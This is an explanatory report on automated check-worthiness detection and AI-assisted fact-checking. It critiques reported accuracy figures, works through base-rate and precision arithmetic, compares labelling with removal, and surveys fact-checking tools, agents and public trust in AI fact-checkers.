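Amatya and colleagues emphasise a 34% gain for Gemma, but this is in an average weighted by class size. Gemma had flagged 66% of the sentences as check-worthy when only 26% were, and most of the gain came from rejecting more of the sentences that were not. Some errors may also be reasonable disagreements with the labels. In the 2015 ClaimBuster study, even the best annotators differed from the experts in 15% of their judgements on test sentences.

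Fine-tuned models appear to be much more accurate than prompted ones on *MultiCW*, a dataset of 123,722 texts in 16 languages. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) report 92% accuracy for the best fine-tuned model and 79% for the best of 15 language models that received only instructions. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models have also consistently beaten prompted ones in the CheckThat! competitions.

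Part of the advantage in *MultiCW* may come from how Hyben and colleagues built the dataset. Its formal check-worthy texts come from fact-checking material, while its other formal texts come from Wikipedia. A trained model could learn to recognise Wikipedia, which would help to explain its 97% accuracy on formal texts, compared with 87.5% on informal texts.

The dataset also contains equal numbers of both classes, unlike a real feed. If the model made errors at the same 12.5% rate on ClaimBuster's 1,000 tweets, it would flag 34 of the 39 check-worthy tweets and wrongly flag 120 others.

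### A system with 98.65% accuracy

Si, Datta and Naskar (2020) report far higher accuracy in *A New Approach to Claim Check-Worthiness Prediction and Claim Verification* for a system that selected check-worthy sentences from the first two presidential debates of 2016. Lespagnol and colleagues give the number of check-worthy sentences in the same debates, which allows a comparison between the system and a program that always answers "no".

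| | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,403 | 1,303 |
| Check-worthy sentences | 37 (2.6%) | 25 (1.9%) |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| System's accuracy | 98.65% | 99% |
| System's errors | 19 | 13 |

Si and colleagues report that the system never flagged a sentence that was not check-worthy, but it found only 18 of the 37 check-worthy sentences in the first debate and 12 of the 25 in the second. Its F1 for the check-worthy class was about 0.65 in both debates.

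Even that result depends on information that would not exist during a live debate. The system weights words by how they occur in fact-checking articles from NBC News and *The Washington Post*, and gives no weight to words absent from those articles, so it can learn which sentences journalists have already written about. Si and colleagues also do not describe a separate set of sentences for testing.

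A second stage gives verdicts, using cosine similarity and sentiment. It finds the passage in the articles closest to each claim, scores both with VADER and calculates

t = sentiment of the claim − sentiment of the passage

A claim counts as true if t is at least 0.40, half true from 0.20 to 0.40, and false below 0.20. Negative phrases in an article, such as "it's a lie", raise t, although Si and colleagues reason that articles about false claims contain such phrases and that t should therefore be negative. If a neutral claim scores 0 and the article debunking it scores −0.5, t is 0.5 and the claim counts as true. A neutral claim with a neutral confirmation has a t of 0 and counts as false.

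The verdicts were right for 11 of 17 claims in the first debate (64.7%) and 10 of 16 in the second (62.5%). The results for each class imply that nine of the 16 claims in the second debate were false, so answering "false" every time would have been right for nine claims, only one fewer. The researchers had also chosen the thresholds after examining claims with known verdicts.

### When falsehoods are rare

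High accuracy can be misleading for a program that detects false posts. Suppose 2% of 10,000 posts are false, and the program catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It classifies 90% of all posts correctly, but only 180 of the 1,160 posts it flags are false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| True posts | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
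| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The detector is right about 9,000 posts, or 90%, yet only 180 of its 1,160 flags are right, or 15.5%. Flagging nothing would be 98% accurate. With p as the share of posts that are false, r as the share of false posts caught and f as the share of true posts wrongly flagged, the precision is

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If half the posts were false, as in many test sets, the same detector would have a precision of 90%. To reach 90% when only 2% are false, it could flag at most 20 of the 9,800 true posts instead of 980.

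### Ranking, labelling and removal

The same detector can help a reviewer decide which posts to read first. Someone who reads all 1,160 flagged posts will find 180 false ones, whereas 1,160 random posts would contain about 23. A wrong flag wastes a little of the reviewer's time, and a newsroom with few staff can read only the posts with the highest scores. As the live test of RealTiCheck showed, the best threshold depends on whether missed claims or wasted time matter more.

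Attaching a warning to every flagged post would mark 980 true posts as false, or 5.4 wrong labels for each right one. Labelling would be worthwhile only if a correct warning did at least 5.4 times as much good as a wrong one did harm. A platform could instead label only the highest-scoring posts, or have a person confirm each label first.

The same errors are more serious when posts are removed instead of labeled, because readers can argue with a label but can't see or correct a deleted post, and the author has to appeal to get it back. With these error rates, automatic removal would delete 980 true posts along with 180 false ones.

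An overall error rate can also hide that some people's true posts are flagged more often than others'. A victim's account of an attack and a warning about a flood may both be true and highly emotional. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,800 true posts are like these, and the detector flags 400 of them along with 580 of the other 8,800. It still flags 10% of true posts overall, but people writing about an attack or a flood are about six times as likely as others to lose a true post.

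The closest measurement is from Tahmasebi and colleagues' tone experiments, in which Llama labeled real celebrity stories fake far more often after they were rewritten in a negative tone than in a neutral one. Error rates for survivors' accounts or disaster warnings could be higher or lower, and a platform would need to measure them before removing anything automatically. In a review queue, a high score for such posts may even help, because a person would see an urgent warning sooner.

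### Tools in use

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, supplies software that processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. A version of BERT labels each sentence by type of claim and removes those that fact-checkers rarely want, such as predictions. This leaves tens of thousands, which users can filter by topic. The software then looks for earlier fact-checks that match, and journalists check the claims.

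The tools can also rank claims by the harm they are likely to cause. According to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, the ranking applies a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of Africa Check, who studied how falsehoods led to events such as attacks on health workers during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Likely harm is a more direct reason to check a claim than emotional wording, since a false claim about a cure can be dangerous even when it is calmly worded.

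Fact-checkers who used the tools in Arabic mostly found them helpful. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports a survey of 15 of the more than 25 organisations in a trial. Thirteen said the tools made their work much faster, and 12 said they could check speeches live, including seven that previously could not. These are users' impressions, collected by the supplier, and do not show how many important claims the software missed. The organisations lost access in 2025 after Google cut its funding. That year, 29 organisations in 14 countries used Full Fact's tools, according to its annual review (Full Fact, 2026).

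The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in February 2026. About 53% had made AI tools part of their work, mostly for research and translation, and another 28% had tried them. 73% expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, while 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier.

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 but continued it elsewhere. In the survey, the share of organisations taking part in the programme fell from 61% to 56%, and about 15% worked with TikTok.

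### Agents that do most of the checking

Caulfield expects a much faster change, and predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising AI agents that check claims in batches. Caulfield's own agent checked 82 photos overnight. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf and found that the Xbox version came out in June 2005. It also found an interview implying that the two singers first met around 2009. Neither clue depends on emotional wording, and a search for texts similar to the caption would probably have missed the Xbox clue.

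Caulfield considers the results better than almost anyone could produce but says humans still need to validate them. The account gives selected examples and no error rate, so it shows what an agent can do at its best but not how often it fails.

Full Fact has documented failures by AI tools that the public uses. In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, and Google Lens presented fake images as real scenes from a knife attack on a train in Huntingdon. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation when asked about false claims in circulation, in some cases after Full Fact had published articles on those claims. A chatbot may therefore not use a fact-check that has already been published. These cases are not enough to estimate an error rate, and a general chatbot may do worse than an agent built for checking.

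### Trust in AI and human fact-checkers

People may trust an AI fact-checker for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment led by Penn State researchers. They showed 291 people in the United States six headlines as simulated social media posts, labeled as fact-checked by an AI system or by people. Each participant saw a reference to contradicting evidence, a note about suspicious wording, or no explanation.

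Participants trusted the two about equally overall. They thought machines were objective and accurate but lacked human judgement, and the researchers concluded that these beliefs cancelled each other out. An experiment of this size could miss a small difference in trust. Participants also preferred some explanation to none.

They trusted AI more for spotting telltale wording and people more for combining evidence from several sources, but S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, believes AI can be much better than people at sifting such evidence. Trusting AI on wording is also risky for readers, because a note about suspicious wording may sound convincing even when the post is true.
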